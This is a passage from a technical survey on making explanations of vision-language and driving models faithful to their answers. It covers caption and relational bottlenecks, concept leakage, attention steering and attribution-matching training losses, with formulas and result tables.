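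Without the second loss, the text collapsed. For a photograph of a lynx, the explanation was the word "when" over and over. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, was still 66.6%, only slightly below the 67.8% of the full system. This was possible because the standard classifier also received the image features. When Yamaguchi and Nishida gave the classifier only text, the results depended heavily on which model had written it:

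| Model that wrote the text | ImageNet accuracy, text only | ImageNet accuracy, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 18.3% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 with Vicuna | 73.7% | 74.4% |

With BLIP, the answer evidently depended mostly on the image, so the text explained it poorly. They also replaced the explanations of bird photographs with random words, which lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 44.4%. They take this drop as a sign that the text is a reliable explanation. But a classifier that still gets 44% right on fine-grained bird classes when its text is random must be relying heavily on the image, and the strange input may itself have caused some of the drop.

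In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) remove the image from the second stage. A fixed vision-language model writes several captions, software deletes class names and broader category terms, and a text classifier predicts the class from the remaining text. Training the classifier does not change the captioner, so the two cannot develop a private code. Adding one characteristic phrase of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy on the hardest classes by 12 to 14 points.

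This is a real bottleneck, but the captions are long descriptions that don't give reasons for the classification. To find out which phrases mattered, Cagliyan and colleagues had to delete phrases and measure the effect on the classifier. The captioner may also have recognised the bird before describing it, and filled in details typical of the species. As they acknowledge, the method can't explain an existing vision model, since it replaces that model with a new one.

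Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, apply a similar idea to question answering without any training. A vision-language model looks at the image and writes up to five relations, each with an importance score between 0 and 1. It then answers from the question and the relations, without the image. For each relation $r_k$, the model computes the probability of the next word $y$ separately, and combines the results as

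$$\hat p(y) \propto \prod_k p(y \mid r_k, q)^{\bar s_k}$$

where $q$ is the question, including any answer words already written, and $\bar s_k$ is the importance score after a softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. Because the original scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight can be only about 2.7 times the smallest. A relation that the model rates as irrelevant therefore still has a noticeable effect on the answer.

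The table shows accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The comparison method writes free text before answering and keeps the image as input. For the "random" columns, Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the model's text with text drawn at random from a set written by a stronger model.

| Model | Direct answer | Free text, image in view | Same, random text | Relations, no image | Same, random relations |
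|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7% | 52.0% | 26.1% | 55.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 44.2% | 24.6% | 4.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.4% | 54.6% | 32.6% | 48.0% | 11.8% |

Qwen and InternVL kept at least half of their accuracy when they received irrelevant text along with the image, which is good evidence that their own text had not fully determined their answers. Accuracy fell much further when they received irrelevant text without the image. The remaining accuracy may come from guessing, since the last stage still receives the question.

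One of their examples shows what this guarantee leaves out. Asked what food is on the plate near the fork, the model wrote that a pancake is near the fork, has butter on top and is on the plate. All three relations already contain the answer, so the last stage has little to do except copy it. The relations are a faithful account of that stage, but the model recognised the pancake earlier, when it had access to the whole picture, and the relations don't show how. If a model wrote "people, are playing, tennis", the same question about the court and the rackets would arise one step earlier.

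### The cost in accuracy

The usual objection to a strict bottleneck is that it makes answers worse. *MIRL* gives a compact statement of why. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$, reached through a description $D$, *MIRL* (2026) gives the bound

$$I(a; I \mid q) \le I(D; I \mid q)$$

where $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ is again mutual information. The answer cannot contain more information about the image than the description preserves. *MIRL* offers this as an analogy for models that keep the image in view, but it applies directly when they answer from the description alone.

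The loss in accuracy varies a lot between tasks. Cagliyan and colleagues' captions gave 93.7% accuracy on types of food, slightly more than the 92.6% of a strong system that uses image features. On species of flowers they gave 84.2%, compared with 99.2%. The systems use different vision models, so the bottleneck may not account for the whole difference. Food is probably easier to identify from a description than a flower that differs from its relatives in a small detail of shape.

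Better descriptions can reduce the loss in accuracy. The gap between text alone and text with the image shrank from about 50 points with BLIP to less than 2 with LLaVA. In the relational system, relations written by Gemini 3 Flash raised Qwen's accuracy on GQA from 55.0% to 59.3%, close to the 60.7% it scored when answering directly. However, a stronger model may also have put more correct answers into the relations. Some of the loss comes from the way the system combines relations. On a sample of 100 questions, Qwen scored 53% with the product formula and 59% when it read all the relations together, still without the image.

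A drop in accuracy can also be useful evidence. If a model answers well from the picture but badly from its own description, the description must omit something the original answers depended on. This omission would go unnoticed in an unrestricted model with a fluent explanation.

### Leakage

A bottleneck leaks when it carries information beyond what its labels describe. Researchers have studied this mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named properties, such as "black wings", and then predict a class from that list. For example, let $z = x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if there is a court and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is the same for a racket. Someone could accurately label $z$ "racket", because it is at least 2 exactly when there is a racket. But $z$ also indicates whether there is a court, and the answer head can use that information.

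Under the formal definition in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), a concept's representation $\hat C_i$ leaks information about the task if it carries more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does, that is, if $I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$. It can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate score for each kind of leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found in synthetic experiments that the number of features and concepts strongly affects how much leaks.

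Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training has an obvious gap. It rewards each component $z_j$ for predicting its concept $c_j$ but does not penalise it for containing anything else. They add an information-bottleneck penalty and maximise

$$\log q(y \mid z) + \beta\sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma\sum_j D_{KL}\!\left(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\right)$$

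The last term is large when the image $x$ determines more about $z_j$ than the concept does. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls $z_j$ towards one fixed value for "yes" and another for "no". Added noise blurs the small differences that could carry hidden information.

They then left some known properties out of the list of concepts and measured how much the representation still revealed about them. In this table, leakage is the percentage of uncertainty about those properties that the representation removes, beyond what the concepts explain.

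| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the two datasets of simple objects, the named concepts provide little information about the class, so most of the ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy must have come from leakage. Even a little leakage can be enough. With a weaker penalty, leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%. The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by three points and barely reduced leakage. Concept accuracy hardly changed, so checking that the concepts are correct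 would not have revealed any of this.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete in practice. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model trained to avoid leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unlabelled features reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. Its training included an extra loss on the answers it gave when all the concepts were set to their correct values, so correcting its concepts by hand still improved its answers. The ability to make such corrections is one of the main reasons for using these models. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unlabelled information is enough to fill the gaps in the list and stays separate from the parts that represent the concepts.

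The leaky model's largest concept weights also looked normal. On average, 4.3 of the five largest for each class matched those of the model without leakage, about the same overlap as between two training runs of the model without leakage. But 500 small weights can add up, and the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that they did.

The defence is convincing for someone who wants an accurate model that they can correct. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage could not explain any more. That is true, but such a model also has less to explain, because its answers depend only on the concepts it names. With a leaky model, a reader cannot tell from the list of concepts whether it would still answer "tennis" without the rackets, because the court may be among its unnamed features.

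## Steering the explanation generator's attention with the answer predictor's

Attention steering uses the answer predictor's attention to influence which shared features the explanation generator attends to, so that it concentrates on the regions that mattered for the answer. Unlike a bottleneck, which restricts what the system can use for either output, it leaves the shared features unchanged. Ambsdorf suggested using UNITER's attention maps to bias what GPT-2 attends to in e-UG, but left this as future work. The fullest experiment on the idea is an older one on self-driving cars.

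### Reusing, biasing and matching attention maps

An attention layer gives each image region $i$ a score $s_i$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted sum of the regions' feature vectors $x_i$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The weights form the attention map. We write $\alpha^A$ for the answer predictor's map and $\alpha^E$ for the explanation generator's.

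The simplest option is to reuse the answer predictor's attention map. The model in *VQA-E* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2018) computes one weighted sum of image features, combines it with the question, and produces both the answer and the explanation from the result. The generator in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2018) also receives the features that the answer predictor attended to. The PJ-X generator, described in *Attentive Explanations*, instead computes a second map.

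A softer option is to let the generator compute its own scores and add a bias to them. Ambsdorf gives no formula, but a natural choice is the logarithm of the answer predictor's weights:

$$\tilde s_i = s^E_i + \lambda \log \alpha^A_i, \qquad \tilde\alpha_i \propto \alpha^E_i\,(\alpha^A_i)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the generator's map is unchanged, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the answer predictor's map more influence. Some recent systems just add a constant $\lambda$ to the scores of a few chosen regions. As Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, this multiplies those regions' weights by $e^\lambda$ before the layer rescales all the weights to sum to 1. With $\lambda = 4$, regions that held 1% of the attention receive about 36%.

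Developers can also leave the generator's map free and add a training penalty for differing from the answer predictor's. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\alpha^A \,\|\, \alpha^E) = \sum_i \alpha^A_i \log\frac{\alpha^A_i}{\alpha^E_i}$$

It is zero when the maps are identical, and it becomes very large if the generator gives almost no attention to a region that the answer predictor attended to.

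Suppose the answer predictor puts 90% of its attention on the tennis court and 10% on the racket, while the generator on its own would put 20% on the court and 80% on the racket. Reusing the map gives the generator the 90–10 split. The logarithmic bias gives 69–31 with $\lambda = 1$ and 95–5 with $\lambda = 2$. The KL penalty is 1.15, which pushes the generator towards the 90–10 split during training. But the generator can keep attending to the racket if doing so lowers the explanation loss by more than it raises the penalty, and nothing enforces a match after training.

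### Explanations for a driving model

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) compared reuse and the KL penalty. The researchers collected explanations for 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors and wrote what the driver was doing and why, such as "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The annotators could only infer the drivers' reasons, and their explanations contained no information about any model's reasons.

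The answer predictor here is a controller that predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. It divides each frame into a 12-by-20 grid of regions, computes 64 features for each, and uses attention to combine them into one vector of 64 numbers. Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and froze it before training the explanation generator, so the explanations could not change what the controller relied on. In Li and colleagues' model, which learns both tasks together, the explanation loss can shift the shared map towards whatever people tend to mention.

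With "strong alignment", the generator receives the controller's attended vectors, one per frame. With "weak alignment", it computes its own attention map, with a KL penalty for diverging from the controller's. A third version computes its own map without the penalty. All three also receive the predicted acceleration and change of course, and select which frames to use for each word.

Kim and colleagues also varied a sparsity penalty that makes the controller concentrate its attention on fewer regions. The table gives the controller's average error and the explanations' CIDEr-D scores, which measure overlap with the human explanations.

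| Sparsity penalty | Acceleration error (m/s²) | CIDEr-D, no alignment | CIDEr-D, strong alignment | CIDEr-D, weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 2.33 | – | 63.4 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 2.68 | – | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| 1000 | 5.02 | – | – | – |

Kim and colleagues ran the version without alignment only without the sparsity penalty, and it scored 62.0. At that setting, strong alignment added just 0.2 points and weak alignment 2.2. The rest of the gain, up to the best scores of 66.1 and 69.5, appeared as the controller's attention became sparser. A sparser map may guide the generator better, in which case the gain is due to alignment. But the penalty also changes the controller's features and predictions, which the unaligned generator uses too, so the unaligned version might also have improved with the penalty.

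Sparsity also made the controller less accurate. At the setting with the best explanations, the acceleration error was 17% higher than without the penalty, and at the next setting it was more than double. The error in the change of course rose less, from 6.1 to 6.9 degrees over the whole range of settings. Part of the improvement in the explanations may therefore come from replacing the controller with a slightly worse one that is easier to explain.

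Human judges found little difference between the versions. In a random sample of 250 clips, at least two of three judges rated the explanation correct for 64.0% of clips without alignment, 62.4% with strong alignment and 66.0% with weak alignment. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The versions also differed in their sparsity settings, because both aligned versions used a penalty of 100.

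### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

Neither CIDEr-D nor the judges' ratings measure whether an explanation describes the controller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the higher scores a sign of greater plausibility. In one of their examples, the controller attends to the vehicle in front. The aligned generators' output is that the car in front is moving slowly, while the unaligned generator's is that the car is turning right. This is encouraging, but a better test would be to edit the front vehicle out of the video and check whether the controller's prediction and the explanation both change.

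Strong alignment guarantees that all the visual information in the explanation comes through the same 64 numbers per frame that the controller used. An unaligned generator could describe a pedestrian the controller had ignored, but a strongly aligned one could do so only by guessing or by using traces of the pedestrian left in those numbers.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment may have scored lowest with the judges because the controller attends to places where something important could be, such as where a stop sign might stand, and this confuses the generator. If so, following the controller more closely made the explanations less convincing, even though that version has the best claim to being faithful. But the difference was four clips, which may be due to chance.

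### Whether attention shows what mattered

Steering can help only if the answer predictor's map shows what the answer depended on. Kim and colleagues argue that regions outside the attended area cannot affect the controller's output. That is roughly right if the weights are fixed, since a region with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, but the controller computes the weights from the image. If a pedestrian stepped into a region with almost no weight, the weight could rise and the car could brake. This matters in driving because people often explain an action by what is absent, and a map cannot show whether a region mattered because it was empty. The word "clear", as in "because the street is clear", appears 3,660 times in the human explanations.

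High attention to a region does not prove that the region influenced the output either. Kim and Canny had earlier tested which attended regions affected a controller's output and removed those that did not, eliminating about 60% of the strongly highlighted pixels. Kim and colleagues considered this filtering desirable but left it for future work, so their explanation generators may have learned to follow many regions that did not affect the controller's output.

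Researchers had a wider debate in 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions, mostly over small text classifiers with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agreed with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, and whether very different weights would change the prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the results of both tests as largely negative. Attention did not consistently correlate with the other measures, and shuffled or deliberately different weights often produced nearly the same output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that Serrano and Smith modified attention weights and found that the weights often failed to identify the representations that mattered most.

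Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that these results do not rule out attention as an explanation. They mainly disputed the argument from alternative weights, because a valid explanation does not have to be the only one. They proposed tests for deciding when attention is informative, but they also found alternative weights with one of them, which suggests that attention is not always faithful.

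Different attention weights can produce the same prediction, but this is a smaller problem for strong alignment than for other kinds of steering. Suppose two regions of a tennis court have nearly identical feature vectors. Moving attention from one to the other barely changes the weighted sum, so the prediction stays the same and the map is ambiguous. Strong alignment gives the generator the sum, which is nearly the same either way. The ambiguity matters more if the generator receives only the map and applies it to different features or uses it to mask pixels.

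Jain and Wallace's comparison with word removal is more worrying, because it concerns whether the attended inputs affect the output at all. Recent results on vision-language models vary a good deal:

| Study | What the researchers masked | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Decompose, Look, and Reason* | Regions with the most attention | 47.3 points |
| *Decompose, Look, and Reason* | The same number of random regions | 6.1 points |
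| Mann and colleagues | The 30% of image patches with the most attention | 8.2 to 11.3 points |

The large drop in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) was in a model with a dedicated component for finding visual evidence. The table's first two rows are good evidence that this component's attention identifies what the answers need. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied three ordinary models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found a much smaller effect. The tests used different questions, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable. The AnswerMap results also suggest a limited effect, though, since masking by attention changed more answers than random masking but far fewer than the best methods did.

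Mann and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.001) between the concentration of a model's attention and whether its answer was correct. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps correctly separated right answers from wrong ones only 52% to 55% of the time. These findings count against treating a sharp map as a sign of a reliable answer, but they are not evidence against steering, because a map could show exactly what a wrong answer depended on.

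Attention over an image also leaves out every other input. Kim and colleagues' controller receives the car's speed and course and some navigation data. A simpler network's average course error fell from 12.1 to 6.7 degrees when it received these inputs and four frames instead of one. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing information about the car's motion and route from newer driving models greatly worsened their plans, while removing their written reasoning made little difference. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that such tests compare separately trained models, so they cannot show what any one model's plan depends on. Still, if a controller slows the car mainly because the car was already slowing down, an explanation based on the controller's visual attention will probably name the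 wrong cause.

### The same region but a different feature

Even a perfectly accurate attention map shows only where the relevant information came from. Suppose the controller and the generator both attend to a van ahead. The controller might use only the van's apparent size, which indicates its distance, while the generator uses features that distinguish vans from other vehicles. "Because a van is in front" would then suggest that the vehicle's type mattered, although the controller would have braked for anything of that size.

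If $x$ is the feature vector of the van, the controller can compute $u \cdot x$ and the generator $v \cdot x$, where $u$ and $v$ are different directions. Identical attention maps do not restrict $u$ or $v$. Li and colleagues similarly warn that attention cannot fully reveal what a model takes from a region, and that a model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly.

Recent models do make such errors. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that vision-language models often attend to the right evidence but don't use it to answer correctly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention falls on the right part of an image but the text gives that part the wrong attribute. The paper interprets this as the model inventing a plausible explanation that overrides the visual evidence. The model may instead have misperceived the attribute, in which case the wrong description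 could still faithfully describe what led to the answer.

### Recent attempts at steering

*Faithful Attention Explainer* (Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci, 2024) comes closest to testing Ambsdorf's proposal. The researchers trained a generator with its own attention over an image classifier's features. When generating explanations, they replaced the generator's attention map with a Grad-CAM map, a heat map computed from the classifier's gradients. For one photograph, the explanation changed from "He is wearing a helmet and riding a skateboard" to one about standing on a skateboard and going down a flight of stairs.

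To measure faithfulness, Rong and colleagues found the object or body part nearest the peak of the Grad-CAM map, then checked whether the explanation mentioned it and how well the wording matched human descriptions. Steering raised the score from 39.4 to 44.3 on photographs of birds, and from 28.4 to 29.8 on only 150 photographs of human activities. This is good evidence that steering changes what a generator writes about, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the same Grad-CAM maps steered and scored the explanations. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong part of a bird, an explanation that mentions that part still gets a better score.

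The modest gains may be partly due to passing the Grad-CAM values through a softmax. If the values ranged from 0 to 1, as they often do, no region could get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the maps would steer attention only weakly.

*DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to driving with a newer vision-language model. A separate module predicts the car's action and scores the objects in view, and the explanation generator then randomly masks image patches outside the high-scoring objects. The explanations' CIDEr score rose from 1.54 without the object scores to 2.15 with them, almost matching the 2.16 reached with objects that people marked.

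Ling and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and their design gives reason to doubt it. They trained the map to match the human-marked objects as well as to help predict the action, so it partly shows what people consider important. The module ranked the marked object first in only 47.0% of cases and in the top three in 63.2%. The explanations still scored nearly as well as they did with the correct objects, which suggests that CIDEr is not very sensitive to what the map highlights. Some explanations were also wrong about the highlighted object. For example, one placed a pedestrian on the left when the pedestrian was crossing from the right.

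Most other recent work steers attention for different purposes. *SAGE* (2026) raises the attention scores of regions relevant to the user's question and lowers the rest, without any training. *GazeVLM* (2026) suppresses attention outside selected regions during training, so that the model learns to concentrate on them even after the suppression is removed. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a model when its heat maps match human annotations. *DriveStack-VLA* (2026) uses a KL penalty much like Kim and colleagues', but to improve driving plans. None of these methods uses the map behind a model's answer to steer its explanation. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), developers of driving models now mostly encourage agreement between language and action through training data, losses and rewards.

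Prasad and colleagues steered the action instead of the explanation in Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes its reasoning and then plans a path. They increased attention to the vehicle ahead in 50 simulated lane changes. With the strongest bias in the last eight layers, the planned path moved by about 17 centimetres on average, and by up to 140 centimetres sideways. The written reasoning never changed, but this doesn't show that the text is robust, because when they checked each step of the computation, they found that the bias had never reached the part of the model that writes it. They also did not try biasing attention to other regions, so the path may have responded to any disturbance of attention, not to the vehicle in particular.

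The result still shows that changing visual attention can change what a car plans to do without changing its stated reasons. Conversely, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that inserting reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration barely changed the paths that two driving models planned, as long as the models had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion.

### What steering would involve in e-UG

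Nobody appears to have tested Ambsdorf's proposal on e-UG or a similar system. Parcalabescu and Frank cite the thesis, but measured existing models and did not steer them. The proposal would be harder to apply to UNITER than to Kim and colleagues' controller, which has one attention map per frame. UNITER has many attention heads in every layer, each with its own map, so someone would have to decide which maps to use or how to combine them.

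Because UNITER's vectors are contextualised, GPT-2 could also attend almost entirely to the net's vector and still write about the racket. Steering would have more effect on features taken before UNITER mixes the regions, but those features would not show how UNITER reached its answer. And if GPT-2 still received the question and answer as text, it could mention rackets without using any region.

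Researchers could test whether steering makes the explanations more faithful by steering one copy of GPT-2 with UNITER's attention map for the picture and another with a map from a different picture. They would then remove the objects mentioned in each explanation and measure how much UNITER's answer changes. If it changed equally for both sets of explanations, UNITER's attention would have contributed nothing to their faithfulness. This test would be more informative than attribution similarity, because steering GPT-2 toward the regions that mattered for the answer would tend to raise the similarity score whatever the explanation said.

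## Training losses that reward matching attributions

A faithfulness loss penalises the explanation generator when its explanation relies on different inputs from the answer. It compares how much each input contributed to the answer and the explanation, whereas attention steering acts on where each part of the model attends. Wu and Mooney used such a loss to train FME, the system in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*.

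### How Wu and Mooney's system works

The system segments a photograph into up to 80 objects and computes a vector for each. The answer predictor gives every object an attention weight that depends on the question, then scores the possible answers. Wu and Mooney train the predictor on a large set of questions and answers and freeze it, so the explanations cannot change the answers. The predictor answers 80.3% of the VQA-X test questions correctly.

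The explanation generator receives the attended object vectors $v_i^q$, combined with the question $q$ and a predicted answer $a$:

$$u_i = v_i^q \odot f(a) \odot f(q)$$

$\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication of vectors, and each $f$ is a separate learned layer. The generator is a recurrent network that outputs one word at a time and has its own attention over the vectors $u_i$.

Before the model generates each word, a small layer called the source identifier computes two numbers between 0 and 1. One scales the generator's internal state, which carries the sentence so far, and the other scales the image features. The model can therefore rely more on the sentence so far for a word like "because" and more on the image for a word like "racket". In training, a word counts as visual if it is close in meaning to the name of an object found in the image. The source identifier therefore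 learns which words name visible things, whether or not those things affected the answer.

To compare the answer with the explanation, Wu and Mooney use Grad-CAM, which computes each object's contribution to an output from gradients. They compute one vector of contributions, $g_a$, for the score of the predicted answer and another, $g_e$, for the log-probability of the whole human explanation. The faithfulness score and loss are

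$$S_f = \cos(g_a, g_e), \qquad \mathcal{L}_f = 1 - S_f$$

The generator trains on the sum of the explanation loss, a loss for the source identifier, and $\mathcal{L}_f$. The paper has no answer-prediction loss at this stage because the answer predictor is frozen, although Ambsdorf's summary lists one among the three terms.

### Filtering the human explanations

Wu and Mooney also remove human explanations that do not seem to fit the answer predictor. In their example, the predictor relies mainly on a surfer, so they keep an explanation whose contributions centre on the surfer and reject one whose contributions centre on the waves. They also drop all explanations for questions the predictor got wrong, because people explained only the correct answers.

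The paper gives the cut-off for $S_f$ as $\xi\max(0.02\,it, 1)$, where $\xi$ is 0.3 and $it$ is the number of iterations. This is probably a misprint. If an iteration is one training batch, the cut-off exceeds 1, the highest possible cosine, after 167 batches. The full training set has about 230 batches, so the filter would start rejecting everything during the first of 25 epochs.

The authors probably meant min instead of max, although this is an inference. The cut-off would then rise from almost zero to 0.3 over the first 50 batches and stay there. This fits their stated aim to "jump-start the randomly initialized explanation module", since an untrained generator's gradients carry little information about any explanation. Ambsdorf takes the formula as printed, interprets it as a way to remove many explanations early, and is unsure what advantage that would have.

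Wu and Mooney kept about 15,000 of the 29,459 explanations. By the last epoch, they could not trace about 30% of the human explanations back to the objects behind the answer. The predictor was also wrong on about 17% of the training questions. Together, these two problems roughly account for the loss of half the data.

Wu and Mooney note that the generator may have failed to learn which objects an explanation refers to, so people and the model did not necessarily have different reasons in 30% of cases. They also found few scores between 0.1 and 0.6 and took this as a clear boundary between faithful and unfaithful explanations. But training may have created some of that gap, because only explanations above the cut-off are then used to train the generator, and $\mathcal{L}_f$ raises their scores further.

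According to the paper, the filter also removes a training question altogether when it rejects the human explanation, because each question has only one. The generator is therefore never trained on a better explanation for pictures where people's reasons differ from the predictor's, but it still has to explain such pictures when it is used.

### What the scores show

Wu and Mooney compared three generators, each trained on about 15,000 explanations. They measured $S_f$ on new explanations and used LIME, which hides random sets of objects, reruns the answer predictor and fits a simple linear model to the results. $K$ is the number of objects the linear model may use.

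| Training explanations | Mean $S_f$ | LIME-based score, $K=2$ | LIME-based score, $K=3$ | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.38 | 0.601 | 0.574 | 83.4 |
| Filtered | 0.45 | 0.651 | 0.643 | 85.1 |
| Filtered, with $\mathcal{L}_f$ | 0.56 | 0.705 | 0.678 | 86.7 |

The generator in the first row already received the predictor's attended features and no other information about the picture, yet its mean cosine was only 0.38. Sharing these features did not make the predictor and generator use them in the same way.

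Filtering and the loss both raised $S_f$, but this is weak evidence of greater faithfulness because filtering selects for high $S_f$ and the loss trains the model to increase it. Some of the gain from filtering may also come from removing explanations of answers that the predictor did not give. The random sample probably included such explanations, since Wu and Mooney drew it from the whole training set.

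The LIME-based score is a more independent check, since it relies on hiding objects instead of on gradients. It compares the objects that influenced the answer with the set $L$ of objects linked to words in the explanation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i |w_i| \max_{j\in L}\cos(v_i, v_j)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

where $w_i$ is object $i$'s weight in LIME's linear model and $v_i$ is its feature vector. The rise from 0.601 to 0.705 suggests that the training did more than change the generator's gradients.

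However, the score also gives credit for similar objects. If one player influenced the answer and the explanation links to another, the match may still be close. Linking more objects can only raise the score, which favors generators that link more words. The system linked an average of 1.6 words per explanation.

The system also links words to objects using the generator's attention rather than the words' meanings. If the generator attended to the net while writing "rackets", the system would link the word to the net and could still score well. Wu and Mooney partly checked for this by asking people how well the highlighted objects matched the linked words. About 70% of the ratings were positive, so many of the links may still be bad.

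### How the loss can make an explanation worse

The loss changes which objects the generator uses to produce a human sentence without changing the sentence itself. In the court-and-racket model, suppose the frozen answer head uses only the court, with weights (1, 0), and the explanation head uses only the racket, with weights (0, 1). The cosine is 0, so $\mathcal{L}_f = 1$. The explanation head can reduce $\mathcal{L}_f$ to zero by changing its weights to (1, 0), without increasing the explanation loss, because the two cues always occur together in training.

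Before this change, erasing the racket from the picture at least removed the sentence. Now the sentence stays, so it is wrong about both the edited picture and the answer, even though the attributions match perfectly.

Filtering helps with this problem because it selects sentences. The racket sentence starts with a score of 0, so the filter would discard it before the loss could attach it to the court. But an explanation that scores 0.4 passes, and the loss then pulls it towards whatever the answer depends on. Filtering and the loss work best together, and using the loss alone would be risky.

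A generator can also satisfy a gradient-based loss without changing what it depends on. Suppose its score for the racket sentence is

$$e = \min(2x_2, 1) + 0.01x_1$$

where $x_1$ stands for the court and $x_2$ for the racket. When both are present, the first term has levelled off, so the gradient is (0.01, 0) and points only at the court. Its cosine with the answer head's gradient is 1. Yet erasing the racket lowers the score from 1.01 to 0.01. Integrated gradients would detect this particular trick, but training on integrated gradients could encourage others. A safer approach is to train with one kind of measure and test with another, preferably one that removes objects and reruns both parts.

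### When the answer can move too

Freezing the answer predictor gives the explanation a fixed target. Under joint training, the system can also reduce $\mathcal{L}_f$ by changing what the answer depends on. If both heads in the example are trained and learn equally fast, their attributions converge to (½, ½). The attributions then match partly because the answer predictor has changed, and erasing the racket now cuts the "tennis" score by half.

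Training a model to answer for the reasons people give is not always bad. The explanation becomes a better description of the retrained model, and people's reasons may be better than the ones the model used before. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) does this deliberately, encouraging correct answers to depend on image regions taken from human explanations or from important words in the question and answer. The aim is to answer well when the usual links between questions and answers change.

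Joint training with a faithfulness loss could change a model's answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know why the existing model gives them. It could also make the model rely on a less reliable cue just because people tend to mention it. Researchers who use such a loss should therefore report how the answer's attributions changed, as well as how closely they match the explanation's.

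### What the later reimplementation tested

No code was available, so Kayser and colleagues rebuilt the system for *e-ViL* with help from the system's first author. They rebuilt only the base version, without the filter or the faithfulness loss. The filter was hard to reproduce from the paper's description, which is unsurprising given the printed formula, and the loss did not improve performance for them.

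Their base version came fairly close to the original on text overlap, with a lower CIDEr score (77.9 against 81.2) and a slightly higher METEOR score (19.2 against 19.0). This casts doubt on the claim that the loss improves the wording of explanations. Whether it improves faithfulness remains open, because they did not report $S_f$ or the LIME-based score. FME's scores in their benchmark are not evidence about faithfulness training either, because they tested a version without it.

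### Contrastive and consistency objectives

Later systems for visual question answering often train for agreement between an answer and the text of its explanation. *S3C* (Suo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) rewards candidate explanations according to how well they support answering the question. This discourages explanations that contradict the answer, but the unfaithful tennis sentence would earn the same reward as a faithful one.

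Lai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Faithful Natural Language Explanation Using Multi-Level Contrastive Learning in VQA*, come closer to matching attributions. Their model, MCLE, writes an explanation and then an answer. It trains with three contrastive losses, which pull a representation $y$ towards a suitable partner $x$ and push it away from a set $S$ of unsuitable ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x,y)/\tau)}{\sum_{\hat x\in S}\exp(\text{sim}(\hat x,y)/\tau)}$$

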